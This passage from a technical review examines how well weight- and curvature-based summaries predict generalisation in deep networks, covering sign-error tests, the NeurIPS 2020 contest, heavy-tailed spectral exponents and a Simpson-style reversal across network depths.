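They compare two configurations that differ in one setting, such as a depth of two blocks and a depth of three, and call each such comparison an environment. Training each configuration from ten random starting points gives 10 × 10 = 100 pairs of networks. The sign error is

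sign error = ½ × average of [1 − sign(difference in gap) × sign(difference in summary)]

A pair in the right order contributes 0 and a pair in the wrong order contributes 1, so random guessing scores 0.5 on average. The robust sign error is a summary's highest sign error across all environments. If a summary orders every pair correctly in nine of ten environments and every pair incorrectly in the other, its average sign error is 0.1 and its robust sign error is 1.

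Dziugaite and colleagues carried out 10,000 training runs with a block design similar to the earlier one. They varied learning rate, depth, width, the number of training images and the dataset (CIFAR-10 or SVHN). They discarded pairs of runs whose generalisation gaps differed so little that the difference could be noise from the finite test set, and gave more weight to pairs with clearer differences. Only 328 of the 4,000 width comparisons remained, because width hardly affected the gap.

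All 24 summaries had a robust sign error of 1, meaning that each one ordered every pair incorrectly in at least one environment.

The failures depended on which setting changed. Most summaries correctly predicted that more training images would shrink the gap, but some products of weight norms grew with the number of images, mostly in shallow, narrow networks. The effect of depth was harder to predict. One sharpness summary did well when depth increased from three blocks to four but failed completely from four to five, and almost all of its failures with depth were on CIFAR-10. On SVHN alone, the path norm made no errors in any depth environment, though every summary still failed in at least one environment when other settings changed.

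The maximum sign error over thousands of environments is a harsh standard. One failure refutes the claim that a summary always works, but it is weak evidence about how often the summary would mislead someone tuning a network. Dziugaite and colleagues also report the 90th percentile of each summary's sign errors, which was close to zero for many summaries on SVHN. In another test, they fitted a single straight line from each summary to the gap. Even in the worst environment, many of these lines predicted the gap better than a constant did.

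The two studies also disagree on averages. Jiang and colleagues found summaries that predicted the effect of depth well on CIFAR-10, with scores above 0.8, while Dziugaite and colleagues found none that did much better than chance. Most of the networks in the Jiang study used dropout and none in the Dziugaite study did, and the ranges of depth and width also differed. A result can therefore depend on which networks a study trains, even when they all have the same basic design.

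### More recent sweeps

Later studies report higher correlations, but often without fixing the settings. Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron (2025), in *Flatness After All?*, study the curvature of the loss. The Hessian is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, and its eigenvalues σ₁, σ₂, … measure curvature along different directions. Common summaries are the largest eigenvalue and the sum of all of them, known as the trace. Shoham and colleagues instead propose the soft rank:

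soft rank = σ₁/(σ₁ + λ) + σ₂/(σ₂ + λ) + …

Here λ is the weight decay coefficient. A direction adds nearly 1 to the soft rank if its curvature is far above λ and nearly 0 if it is far below. With eigenvalues of 100, 1 and 0.01 and λ = 0.1, the soft rank is about 0.999 + 0.909 + 0.091 = 2.0, while the trace is 101.01. Under certain assumptions, including that the network's predicted probabilities match its accuracy, Shoham and colleagues prove that the expected gap approaches the soft rank divided by the number of training examples.

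They tested two small fully connected networks and a small convolutional one on three image datasets, with the images shrunk to 7 × 7 greyscale pixels. Kendall's τ with the generalisation gap was 0.84 for the soft rank, 0.28 for the trace and 0.08 for the largest eigenvalue. They report one τ for each summary, with no breakdown by architecture or dataset, so these appear to be pooled correlations.

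Another problem is that the formula for the soft rank contains λ, the strength of weight decay, which is itself a training setting. The experiments used seven strengths, the strongest ten million times the weakest. A larger λ lowers the soft rank and usually shrinks the gap, so the soft rank and the gap could correlate even if the curvature were irrelevant. The other successful summary, a log-determinant with a τ of 0.82, also contains λ, while the two weakly correlated summaries do not. Computing τ separately at each strength of weight decay would show how much of the correlation comes from curvature.

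Naganuma, Suzuki and colleagues (2026), in *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as a Generalization Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, combine curvature with the noise in the gradients. Takeuchi's criterion, which dates from 1976, estimates the gap from

trace(H⁻¹C)

where H is the Hessian and C measures how strongly the gradients of individual examples vary. A sharply curved direction adds little if its gradients are quiet. An exact calculation is impractical even for an eight-layer image classifier, which would need nearly 200 terabytes of memory, so Naganuma and colleagues use approximations. They trained more than 5,000 networks with 12 architectures on four datasets.

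The criterion correlated well with the gap only near the neural tangent kernel regime, where a network is so wide that its weights barely move during training and its output is almost linear in them. Elsewhere the correlation disappeared. This agrees with the theory, which requires a unique best set of weights that ordinary networks don't have. Naganuma and colleagues judge closeness to the regime partly by the number of weights per training example, which depends on the architecture. The criterion may therefore work for one architecture and fail for another trained on the same data.

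In *Fourier fractal dimension to predict the generalization of deep neural networks*, Florindo and Misturini (2026) summarise how irregularly the weights change from one pass through the training data to the next. They report that this summary's τ with the gap is 0.680 on CIFAR-10, 0.672 on SVHN and 0.551 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They call these the highest values on all three datasets, but their table gives a higher value on SVHN, 0.676, for an older summary that combines sharpness with the parameter norm.

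The collections were probably small. Without ties, τ is a whole number divided by the number of pairs, and most of the CIFAR-10 values fit a collection of 29 networks. At that size, the lead over the next-best summary (0.680 against 0.613) could easily be due to chance. Florindo and Misturini also trained some networks with their own optimiser, which lowers the fractal dimension by design, and they report no score with the training settings fixed. If that optimiser also reduces the gap in some other way, mixing its networks with the rest would create a correlation between fractal dimension and the gap.

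Among the older summaries in their table, the path norm has a τ of −0.369 on CIFAR-10, which is close in size but opposite in sign to the 0.373 that Jiang and colleagues found on the same dataset.

### Large changes in a summary at similar test error

Sign-based scores ignore how far a summary moves. Zhang and Louis changed one training setting at a time and compared how far the summary and the test error moved. They began with the path norm because it is among the most respected norms. Computing it means squaring every weight, feeding the network an input of all ones, adding up the outputs and taking the square root, with a correction for training set size.

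Zhang and Louis trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, on between 100 and 50,000 images from FashionMNIST, a dataset of small grey pictures of clothing. They used two common optimisers: stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, and Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight.

| Optimiser and learning rate | Path norm on small training sets | Trend with more training images |
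|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum, 0.01 | about 10⁵ | steady fall |
| Adam, 0.01 | about 10⁻¹ | rises and falls |
| Adam, 0.001 | 10⁵ to 10⁶ | fall by a factor of about 10,000 |

The test error was similar in all three cases and fell as the training set grew. Changing the optimiser therefore changed the path norm by a factor of about a million but barely affected performance. There was a hint of this in the earlier study by Jiang and colleagues, where the path norm scored only 0.05 in the trios when the learning rate changed and 0.15 when the optimiser changed. Much of its good overall score came from depth.

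The path norm also kept changing after the network reached 100% training accuracy. It declined slowly with SGD but kept rising with Adam at the same learning rate. Zhang and Louis made the data harder by replacing a share of the training labels with wrong ones. As that share grew, the path norm rose at one learning rate and fell at another that differed by a factor of ten.

Some summaries had the opposite weakness. One that combines the parameter norm with sharpness stayed fairly steady when the optimiser changed. But its values were nearly the same on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, although the networks made far more errors on CIFAR-10.

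To compare many summaries, Zhang and Louis take all pairs of runs with nearly equal test error and calculate

spread = median of |ln(summary of run 1) − ln(summary of run 2)|

A spread of 0.69 means the summary typically differs by a factor of two between equally good networks. The score is this spread minus the spread between runs that differ only in their random starting point. Each score comes from one of six combinations of architecture and dataset, so differences between architectures cannot explain it. Path norms, distances from the initial weights and several sharpness summaries had large spreads, and products of spectral norms had by far the largest.

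The spreads tended to be largest for the deeper architectures on FashionMNIST. They were often smallest for the block design on CIFAR-10, the combination the two earlier studies relied on, so those studies may have understated the problem.

One objection is that the choice of optimiser affects what a network learns, so a good summary should respond to it. Zhang and Louis agree, but reply that the response should be in proportion to the change in the network's predictions. Two networks with equal test error can still have different predictions, because they can make the same number of mistakes on different images. Zhang and Louis therefore also prove a case in which the predictions are identical.

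### Changing the size of the weights without changing the function

Many networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale the outputs of the previous layer to a standard spread. Multiplying that layer's weights by a positive number c then has no effect on the function. If this holds for all the weights θ together, the network is scale-invariant:

f(cθ) = f(θ)

Multiplying the weights by c makes the gradient c times smaller. To change the direction of the enlarged weights by the same amount, each step must be c times longer. The learning rate must therefore be c² times larger, with one factor of c to lengthen the step and the other to make up for the smaller gradient.

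Zhang and Louis extend this reasoning to a whole training run. Start with an ordinary run that uses SGD with momentum, a fixed learning rate η₀ and fixed weight decay. Choose a number α slightly below 1. A second run uses the learning rate

ηₜ = η₀ α^(−2t−1)

at step t, with a matching schedule for the weight decay. Its weights at step t are exactly α^(−t) times those of the first run, so both runs compute the same function at every step. With α = 0.9999, the weights of the second run are about 22,000 times larger after 100,000 steps. The parameter norm is larger by the same factor and the gap is unchanged.

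This freedom can create false correlations in a collection of networks. If the networks trained with a growing learning rate also happened to use more dropout, large norms would go with small generalisation gaps even though the size of the weights had no effect. Jiang and colleagues and Dziugaite and colleagues reduced this risk by merging each normalisation layer into the layer before it and measuring the combined weights. The combined weights do not depend on the original scale, because normalisation divides by the spread of the layer's outputs, which grows with the weights.

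The proof does not cover Adam, so it does not explain the ResNet-50 results. Zhang and Louis suggest that once a network fits its training data, Adam tends to keep inflating the network's class scores, while SGD limits them.

A norm can still be informative if the training rule fixes the scale. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of the support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary. Its training rule picks the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1. The norm of those weights is the inverse of the distance from the boundary to the nearest example, and that distance is relevant to generalisation. Multiplying the weights by ten after training destroys this connection without changing any classification. Shoham and colleagues make a related argument for networks, where a fixed weight decay limits how far the weights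 can be rescaled because it penalises large weights.

### A summary that ignores the trained weights

Zhang and Louis recommend summaries of the function a network computes rather than of its weights. Their main example is an upper limit on the error, and it starts from a simple question. If one picked the weights of an architecture at random, how likely would the network be to label every training example correctly? Call this probability P. For two classes and n training examples, the error ε on new data satisfies

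−ln(1 − ε) < [ln(1/P) + ln n + ln(1/δ) + ln(1/γ)] / (n − 1)

where δ and γ are small allowances for bad luck. Suppose n = 10,000, P = e⁻¹⁵⁰⁰ and both allowances are 0.05. The right-hand side is about 0.152, so the error is below about 14%. An architecture that is more likely to fit the data by chance has a larger P and a lower limit.

In their experiments, this limit rose as they corrupted more labels, was higher for harder datasets (MNIST, then FashionMNIST, then CIFAR-10), and fell with more training data at about the same rate as the error. Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way makes no difference to a fully connected network, and the limit stayed at 0.142. Shuffling the training and test images independently removed any usable pattern, and the error rose to about 50% and the limit to 0.532. With ResNet-50, by contrast, the path norm ranged from 0.016 to 3,375 depending on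 the training choices.

The limit has serious restrictions, most of which Zhang and Louis acknowledge. They estimate P with a mathematical approximation for infinitely wide networks, which leaves out how real networks learn new features. The guarantee applies to a function drawn at random from those that fit the data, which may differ from the one that training finds. P depends only on the architecture and the training data, so every network that shares both receives the same value. The limit therefore cannot rank such networks, and changing the optimiser cannot affect it. The number of weights does not depend on the optimiser either, and Jiang and colleagues found that it predicts generalisation badly.

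### From one architecture to another

If a summary still correlates with the generalisation gap when the architecture is fixed and only the learning rate or batch size changes, differences in depth or layout cannot have produced the correlation. Such experiments can also refute general claims, as in the case of the spectral-norm bound. They are most useful to someone tuning the same architecture over a similar range of settings. They do not show that changing the summary would change the gap.

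Controlled experiments on a single architecture also leave the between-group correlation unknown, because they estimate only ρ_W. Extrapolating from ρ_W to other architectures can go badly wrong. For example, a researcher who varied only the five training settings would find that a larger distance from the initial weights goes with a smaller generalisation gap. Using that pattern to choose a depth, the researcher would tend to choose the wrong one.

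The scale of a summary can also differ between architectures. If every layer's spectral norm is 10% larger, the product of the norms is 2.6 times larger in a 10-layer network and 117 times larger in a 50-layer network. A difference that matters within the shallow design may therefore be negligible compared with the differences between designs. Dividing by the number of layers, or taking a suitable root, makes the values look more comparable, but only data from several architectures can show whether networks with equal adjusted values have equal generalisation gaps.

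Varying depth and width within one design is a modest step in that direction. Jiang and colleagues compared networks of three depths and Dziugaite and colleagues compared five, all built from the same kind of block, but they still reached different conclusions about depth on CIFAR-10. Neither study included networks with skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the next few layers and are standard in modern designs such as ResNet-50. Dziugaite and colleagues left these networks out because it was unclear how many of the theoretical bounds apply to them.

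## The contest models in which the reversal was found

In 2020 the machine learning conference NeurIPS hosted a contest to find summaries that predict generalisation. Entrants submitted code that took a trained network and its training images and returned one number, which was supposed to be larger for networks with larger generalisation gaps. The organisers, Jiang and colleagues, ran the code on their own servers and allowed about five minutes per network.

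The organisers grouped the networks into numbered tasks, each with one image dataset and one family of convolutional networks. Entrants could download Tasks 1 and 2 to test their ideas. Tasks 4 and 5 determined a provisional ranking, Tasks 6 to 9 determined the winners, and there was no Task 3. None of the networks had skip connections, and the organisers trained nearly all of them to about 100% training accuracy.

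The ranking used only Jiang and colleagues' conditional mutual information score from 2019, which ignores the direction of a relationship. A summary could therefore rise with the gap across a whole task, fall as the gap rises among networks of the same depth, and still score well, because both patterns are informative. For this reason, when Martin and Mahoney later analysed Tasks 1 and 2, they looked at the direction of the trend in each group of networks instead of using the contest's score.

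### The winning entry

Natekar and Sharma (2020), in *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning*, describe the solution that won. They rejected weight norms because these cannot be compared when the layout of the layers varies, and looked at how a network represents its training images. One of their summaries is the Davies-Bouldin index, which measures how tightly the images of each class cluster in a layer's activations. For two classes,

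index = (scatter of class 1 + scatter of class 2) / distance between the class centres

If the scatters are 1 and 2 and the centres are 6 apart, the index is 0.5. Doubling every activation doubles all three quantities and leaves the index unchanged, so the index can be compared across layers that differ in scale. A lower index means tighter, better separated classes, which should go with a smaller generalisation gap.

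Another summary measures how well the network classifies blends of two training images from the same class, such as 60% of one cat photograph and 40% of another. A network that has learned what images in the class have in common should still recognise the blend. The third summary is a typical output margin, measured on altered images. Natekar and Sharma argue that two networks can have the same margins on the original images but very different margins on altered copies.

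The clustering index is a ratio designed to be comparable across networks, but the layer used to compute it still had to suit the models being compared. Layers in the middle or towards the end of the network gave the best scores on the public tasks, though Natekar and Sharma found the first layer more suitable for comparing networks with different layouts.

### Scale, shape and their product

All three winning summaries need the training images. Martin and Mahoney wanted to know how much they could learn from the weights alone. In an earlier study of hundreds of public networks, a weight-based summary called AlphaHat had ranked the networks well, and Martin and Mahoney used the contest networks to find out why. AlphaHat combines a scale summary with a shape summary, both computed from the eigenvalues of each layer's matrix X = WᵀW/N.

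The shape summary describes the upper tail of the eigenvalues. Martin and Mahoney fit a power law to it, which means that above some threshold the density of eigenvalues is roughly proportional to

λ^(−α)

With α = 2, eigenvalues near 10 are 100 times rarer than eigenvalues near 1. With α = 4, they are 10,000 times rarer. A small exponent therefore means a heavy tail, with some eigenvalues far above the rest. The standard estimate from n eigenvalues above a threshold λ_min is

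α = 1 + n / [ln(λ₁/λ_min) + ln(λ₂/λ_min) + …]

If the threshold is 1 and the eigenvalues above it are 2, 4 and 8, the logarithms sum to 4.16 and α is about 1.7. If the eigenvalues are 1.2, 1.5 and 2, the sum is 1.28 and α is about 3.3. The fitting program tries many thresholds and keeps the one with the smallest Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, which measures how far the fitted curve deviates from the data. That distance also indicates how well a power law describes the layer's eigenvalues.

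The three summaries of a whole network are averages over its layers:

- Alpha is the average exponent α. Martin and Mahoney leave out layers with an exponent of 8 or more, where the fit is poor or the matrix looks random.
- LogSpectralNorm is the average of log₁₀ λ_max, where λ_max is a layer's largest eigenvalue.
- AlphaHat is the average of α × log₁₀ λ_max, multiplied layer by layer.

Suppose a network has two layers, one with α = 3 and λ_max = 100, the other with α = 4 and λ_max = 10. The base-10 logarithms of λ_max are 2 and 1. Alpha is 3.5, LogSpectralNorm is 1.5, and AlphaHat is (3 × 2 + 4 × 1)/2 = 5.

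Classical learning theory implies that a smaller LogSpectralNorm should go with higher test accuracy. Martin and Mahoney's theory, heavy-tailed self-regularisation, starts from the observation that a layer's eigenvalues look like those of a random matrix at initialisation and develop a heavy tail during training. The theory attributes the tail to correlations learned from the data. A smaller Alpha, which means a heavier tail, should therefore go with higher test accuracy, at least down to an exponent of about 2.

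The two predictions can conflict because, in a clean power law, a heavier tail has a larger top eigenvalue, so a smaller Alpha comes with a larger LogSpectralNorm. In the contest networks, the strength of this relationship varied by group, and the magnitude of Kendall's τ between the two summaries ranged from 0.03 to 0.91.

### The reversal in Task 2

Task 1 contains 96 networks trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs, and Task 2 contains 54 trained on the SVHN house numbers. Martin and Mahoney divided each task into groups they describe as having a fixed depth. They correlated the summaries with test accuracy, so a negative τ means that networks with smaller summary values tend to have higher test accuracy.

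| Group | Depth | LogSpectralNorm | Alpha | AlphaHat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1, 0xx | 4 | 0.41 | −0.55 | −0.06 |
| Task 1, 1xx | 5 | 0.73 | −0.48 | 0.00 |
| Task 1, 2xx | 5 | 0.73 | −0.52 | 0.70 |
| Task 1, 5xx | 8 | 0.60 | −0.10 | 0.10 |
| Task 1, 6xx | 8 | 0.59 | −0.32 | −0.04 |
| Task 1, 7xx | 9 | 0.61 | −0.51 | −0.06 |
| **Task 1, mean of groups** | | **0.61** | **−0.41** | **0.11** |
| Task 2, 2xx | 13 | 0.01 | −0.74 | −0.75 |
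| Task 2, 6xx | 7 | 0.36 | −0.25 | −0.14 |
| Task 2, 9xx | 10 | 0.47 | −0.87 | −0.87 |
| Task 2, 10xx | 10 | 0.60 | −0.67 | −0.38 |
| **Task 2, mean of groups** | | **0.36** | **−0.63** | **−0.53** |

Within the groups, Alpha correlates with accuracy in the direction that heavy-tailed theory predicts, while LogSpectralNorm correlates with it in the opposite direction from what classical theory predicts. The one exception is group 2xx of Task 2, where LogSpectralNorm has practically no relationship with accuracy.

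Pooling the groups in Task 2 reverses both trends. Across all 54 networks, test accuracy falls as LogSpectralNorm increases and rises as Alpha increases. Someone who saw only the pooled data would conclude that classical theory was right and heavy-tailed theory wrong, the opposite of what the trends within the groups suggest. In Task 1, pooling the groups does not change the direction of either trend.

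Martin and Mahoney take this to mean that scale reflects large changes of architecture, such as depth, while shape reflects finer differences from training settings such as batch size, dropout and weight decay.

The evidence for the pooled trends is a set of scatter plots with fitted lines. The rows marked "AVG" in Martin and Mahoney's tables, like the bold rows above, are means over the groups, not pooled correlations. Without the pooled correlations or the variance shares, readers cannot check by how wide a margin Task 2 meets the condition for a reversal.

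The study measured correlations with test accuracy rather than with the generalisation gap. Because training accuracy was almost perfect, a correlation with one has nearly the same size as a correlation with the other, but the opposite sign. A larger LogSpectralNorm went with a smaller gap within most groups of Task 2, but with a larger gap when the groups were pooled.

### What the groups have in common

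Martin and Mahoney describe the groups inconsistently. They say Task 1 has four groups of 24 networks but name six groups, and they say Task 2 has three groups of 18 but name four. The settings they list for each group give totals of 84 networks in Task 1 and 60 in Task 2, instead of the 96 and 54 that the stated group sizes imply.

As with the fractal-dimension results, the published values of τ suggest how many networks each group contains. The values between Alpha and LogSpectralNorm are consistent with groups of 24, 12, 12, 16, 20 and 12 networks in Task 1 (96 in total) and 18, 18, 6 and 12 in Task 2 (54 in total). The groups are named after the leading digits of the networks' identification numbers, so groups 9xx and 10xx are probably a single set of 18 networks of depth 10, split where the numbering reaches 1000. Groups 5xx and 6xx in Task 1 probably mix settings that the authors meant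 to keep apart.

If so, the strongest correlation in the table, −0.87 for Alpha in group 9xx, comes from six networks, which form 15 pairs, 14 of them in the predicted order. But this small group has little effect on the overall result. Weighting the Task 2 groups by their probable sizes changes the mean τ from −0.63 to about −0.58 for Alpha and from 0.36 to about 0.31 for LogSpectralNorm.

A more serious limitation is that Task 2 has only three depths, so the trend across depths rests on three sets of networks, while the within-group trends rest on dozens of networks. Even if depth had no systematic connection with either quantity, three averages would form a steadily rising or falling order one time in three. The Task 2 networks clearly show that pooling can reverse a trend, but they are weak evidence that scale summaries generally predict the effect of depth.

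The groups also differ in more than depth. In Task 1, 1xx and 2xx both have depth 5 but differ in weight decay. The settings listed for 5xx and 6xx, both of depth 8, differ in weight decay and in the number of fully connected layers. Width varies within every Task 1 group, with 256 filters in the convolutional layers of some networks and 512 in others. A correlation within one of these groups therefore combines the effects of width and training settings. In Task 2, by contrast, the organisers varied only batch size, dropout and weight decay at each depth.

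The direction of the depth trend may also depend on whether one averages or sums over layers. Martin and Mahoney reasonably average the logarithms, because a sum would grow automatically with depth. Suppose the average is 0.5 in a 7-layer network and 0.4 in a 13-layer network. The sums are 3.5 and 5.2, so the deeper network has the smaller average but the larger sum. Among networks of the same depth, the average and the sum give identical rankings. Replacing an average with a sum can therefore change the sign of the between-group correlation, and so create or remove a Simpson-style reversal, without affecting any within-group correlation. The spectral-norm bound in the 2019 study by Jiang and colleagues multiplied the norms rather than averaging their logarithms, so its results for depth are not directly comparable.

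### Scale against shape, or one norm against another

Martin and Mahoney also computed a second scale summary, the LogFrobeniusNorm, which uses the sum of all the eigenvalues instead of the largest. In Task 2 its τ with test accuracy was negative in all four groups and averaged −0.57, almost as strong as Alpha's −0.63. This is the sign that classical theory predicts, and it appeared at fixed depth while training settings varied. The result is evidence against separate roles for scale and shape, which would lead us to expect other scale summaries to behave like LogSpectralNorm.

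In Task 1, the correlation for LogFrobeniusNorm was positive in 2xx (0.55) and 7xx (0.58), which are listed as having no weight decay, and negative in 1xx (−0.30) and 5xx (−0.25), which are listed as having it. Weight decay penalises this kind of norm, so it may well affect what the norm indicates. Either way, the two scale summaries differ enough that "scale" is too broad a label for what the reversal shows.

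The shape summary is also open to doubt. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, which measures how badly the power law fits, had an average correlation of −0.66 with test accuracy in Task 2, slightly stronger than the exponent's. Martin and Mahoney note that many contest networks have short, truncated tails, so the program fits a steep line to a narrow range of eigenvalues and produces unusually large exponents. In such networks, Alpha may partly measure whether a heavy tail exists rather than how heavy it is.

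Martin and Mahoney also suspect that many of the networks are overtrained. In most Task 1 groups, and in group 9xx of Task 2, networks with slightly higher training accuracy had lower test accuracy. They think overtraining may explain why Task 1 behaves differently. But varying dropout or weight decay can produce the same pattern without overtraining, because both make the training set a little harder to fit and usually improve test accuracy. And if overtraining weakened Alpha, Alpha should predict accuracy poorly in group 9xx, yet its correlation with accuracy is stronger there than in any other group.

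Martin and Mahoney suggest that designers control norms, directly or indirectly, when they change a network's depth, whereas nobody trains a network to have a small Alpha, so this exponent can reflect what the network has learned. They make no causal claim and say that testing this explanation would require counterfactual experiments.

### Why multiplying the two summaries helps, and when it fails

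AlphaHat shows no reversal in Task 2. Smaller values go with higher accuracy both within each group and when the groups are pooled. Martin and Mahoney think this is because AlphaHat's two factors correct each other, which they think also explains its earlier success with public networks.

The correction depends on which factor changes proportionally more. Suppose that, at a fixed depth, a better network has an exponent of 3 instead of 4 and a log norm of 1.1 instead of 1. The product falls from 4 to 3.3 because the exponent falls by a larger proportion than the log norm rises. Now suppose that, between two depths, the better network has an exponent of 3.3 instead of 3 and a log norm of 0.75 instead of 1. The product falls from 3 to about 2.5 because the log norm changes more. AlphaHat is lower for the better network in both comparisons, although the exponent and the log norm each change in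 opposite directions from one comparison to the other.

The changes may have different sizes in another collection, and in Task 1 they apparently did. AlphaHat's mean τ within the groups was only 0.11, and in group 2xx it was 0.70, strongly in the wrong direction. Alpha alone had the right sign in all six groups. Even in Task 2, AlphaHat did slightly worse than Alpha at fixed depth (−0.53 against −0.63). AlphaHat therefore removed the reversal in one task but was less reliable than Alpha for tuning a network of known depth.

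The product also has a problem with units. If a layer's largest eigenvalue is below 1, its logarithm is negative, so a larger exponent lowers AlphaHat instead of raising it. With λ_max = 0.1, an exponent of 2 contributes −2 and an exponent of 4 contributes −4, so the layer with the lighter tail gets the better score.

### Language models and another reversal

Yang, Theisen and colleagues, including Martin and Mahoney, later studied text instead of images. In *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics* (2022), they trained 360 Transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, to translate German into English. They varied the amount of training data, the learning rate, and either the width or the depth. They then compared 28 summaries with the BLEU score, which rates a translation by its overlap with a human one.

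Unlike the contest networks, these models did not fit their training data perfectly, so the generalisation gap and test performance could diverge. Shape summaries mostly tracked the BLEU score on test data, with heavier tails in the better models. Scale summaries mostly tracked the gap, and their correlation with the BLEU score often had the wrong sign.

Part of this comes from comparisons over time. For each of the 360 runs, Yang and colleagues correlated each summary with the BLEU score and the gap over the course of training. Norms, gaps and test scores can all rise during training, which is enough to make them correlate. But the same division between scale and shape appeared when they compared finished models that differed in a single setting, so training time can't be the whole explanation. The difference between the two targets can't explain the contest reversal either, because the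 targets were nearly equivalent in the contest networks.

The translation models also produced a reversal. Within groups that shared a learning rate or an amount of training data, better models had heavier tails. When Yang and colleagues added models trained with very large learning rates (1.5 and 2.0), better models had lighter tails overall. All the models had the same basic architecture, and the reversal came from the learning rate.

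Yang and colleagues attribute the reversal to poor training, and say that heavy-tailed theory applies to well-trained models. When they kept only the best model for each amount of training data, the predicted trend returned. But this left only five models, which differ mainly in how much data they had. They also chose the models by BLEU score, and selecting on the outcome can create or remove a trend. Someone who has only the weights cannot make the same selection. Excluding models trained with learning rates above a limit fixed in advance would be safer, though it still requires knowing how the models were trained.

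These experiments could not test the effect of depth, because the BLEU score barely changed between four layers and eight. Yang and colleagues therefore used a published set of 24 small BERT models, which are Transformers trained to fill in missing words. The models have six depths, from 2 to 12 layers, and four widths. One shape summary, taken from a curve fitted to the eigenvalues, measures how abruptly their tail is cut off. It correctly indicated that wider models are better, but wrongly indicated that shallower models are better. The distance between the fitted curve and the data had the right sign for both depth and width. As in the contest, a shape summary that works for one kind of change can fail for depth.

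### The shape of a layer biases its exponent

A possible reason for such failures is that the fitted exponent depends on a layer's dimensions as well as its training. Hu, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias*, start from a classical result about random matrices, the Marchenko-Pastur law. If a large matrix has N rows and M columns of independent random entries with variance 1, and M is at most N, the eigenvalues of X lie between

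(1 − √(M/N))² and (1 + √(M/N))²

For a square matrix, the eigenvalues range from 0 to 4. For a matrix four times as tall as it is wide, they range from 0.25 to 2.25. For a layer with 512 rows and 100 columns, like the last layer of a common image classifier with 100 classes, they range from about 0.31 to 2.08. The further a matrix is from square, the closer together its eigenvalues are, even though none of these matrices has been trained.

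Bunched eigenvalues have small ratios to the threshold, which makes the logarithms in the formula for α small and the exponent large. A well-trained but elongated layer can therefore look undertrained. To correct this, Hu and colleagues cut each weight matrix into overlapping blocks that all have the same ratio of rows to columns, combine the blocks' eigenvalues, and fit one exponent to them. For convolutional layers, they fit several exponents and average them.

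Hu and colleagues tested the correction mainly through its practical uses. Pruning removes weights from a trained network to make it smaller, and one method uses the exponents to decide how much to remove from each layer. When they removed 70% of the weights of LLaMA-13B, a language model, using the corrected exponents reduced its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 2,029 to 414. Both values are very poor for a language model. With a better pruning technique and 80% of the weights removed, the perplexity of the smaller LLaMA-7B fell from 96 to 79. These results suggest that the corrected exponents are better for comparing layers within one network, but they don't directly show that averaging them is better for comparing whole networks.

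The bias could still contribute to a reversal across depths. Suppose every network has one elongated layer with an exponent of 6 and the rest have an exponent of 3. Alpha is then (6 + 6 × 3)/7 = 3.4 in a 7-layer network and (6 + 12 × 3)/13 = 3.2 in a 13-layer network. The deeper network has a smaller Alpha although none of its layers is better trained. This effect disappears at a fixed depth, because the elongated layer has the same weight in every average. In Task 1, where the width varies too, the bias could also affect the correlations within groups. Recomputing Alpha for the contest networks using blocks of a fixed shape would show how much of the depth trend remains.

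Yang and colleagues found a related problem with the stable rank, which is the sum of a layer's eigenvalues divided by the largest one. Wider models had a higher stable rank simply because their matrices were larger, so it was a poor guide to quality when width varied.

### How small should the exponent be?

The rule that smaller exponents are better holds only within limits, and researchers disagree about those limits. *SETOL* (2025), a recent statement of heavy-tailed theory, applies the rule to exponents between 2 and 6 and treats 2 as a critical value. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) associates exponents below 2 with overfitting and puts the upper end of the good range at 5 or 6, depending on the layer's aspect ratio. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) gives the good range as 2 to 4 and describes layers above 4 as undertrained. A layer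 with an exponent of 5 is therefore undertrained by this last standard but healthy by the one in *SETOL*.

A lower limit also means that the theory does not predict the same sign for the correlation between Alpha and accuracy in every collection of models. Accuracy should rise as Alpha falls if the exponents run from 2 to 6, but should fall with Alpha if they run from 1 to 2. Yang and colleagues mention this change at 2 as the theoretical reason for the reversal in their models with large learning rates.

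Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, also derive an optimum, with tails that are too light or too heavy both being worse. Mahoney is again a co-author. Their summary, a form of free energy, uses only the final layer. With the recommended choice of its one constant, it equals

a constant + ½ ln(average eigenvalue / geometric mean of the eigenvalues)

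The eigenvalues here are those of WᵀW. For eigenvalues of 4, 1 and 1, the average is 2 and the geometric mean is about 1.59, so the ratio is 1.26. The ratio is lowest, at 1, when all eigenvalues are equal. Doubling the weights doesn't change the ratio, so it is a shape summary. It is rather different from Alpha, because a perfectly even set of eigenvalues gets the best possible score but has no heavy tail.

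Across a large set of public image classifiers of several architectures, the free energy had a Spearman correlation of −0.71 with accuracy, and Wilson and colleagues report strong correlations within the architecture groups as well. This agreement between the pooled and within-group trends is encouraging, because Alpha lacked it in Task 2. But the correlation disappeared for vision transformers and for networks with dropout before the final layer, and the older heavy-tailed summaries did equally badly on these networks. Wilson and colleagues also say that the earlier successes of those summaries held "when comparisons are made within-group".

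The reported correlations for two families of language models are −0.66 and −0.77, but each family has only six members. With six networks, a Spearman correlation needs a magnitude of about 0.89 to be significant at the conventional 5% level, so these results are weak evidence.

### Changing the exponent directly

Correlations cannot show whether a heavy tail helps a network generalise or merely accompanies good training. In *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026) changed the weights directly. They first rescaled ReLU layers by a factor b, the same kind of rescaling that undermines the parameter norm. This leaves a layer's exponent unchanged but can give its norm any value, so they concluded that the norm cannot measure the layer's quality.

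They extend this conclusion to averages over layers, but it does not hold for LogSpectralNorm. In the two-layer network from earlier, with exponents of 3 and 4 and log norms of 2 and 1, setting b = 10 changes the log norms to 4 and −1. Their average stays at 1.5 because the two changes cancel. AlphaHat falls from 5 to (3 × 4 − 4 × 1)/2 = 4 because it gives the layers different weights. The rescaling therefore changes AlphaHat without changing Alpha, LogSpectralNorm or the network's output.

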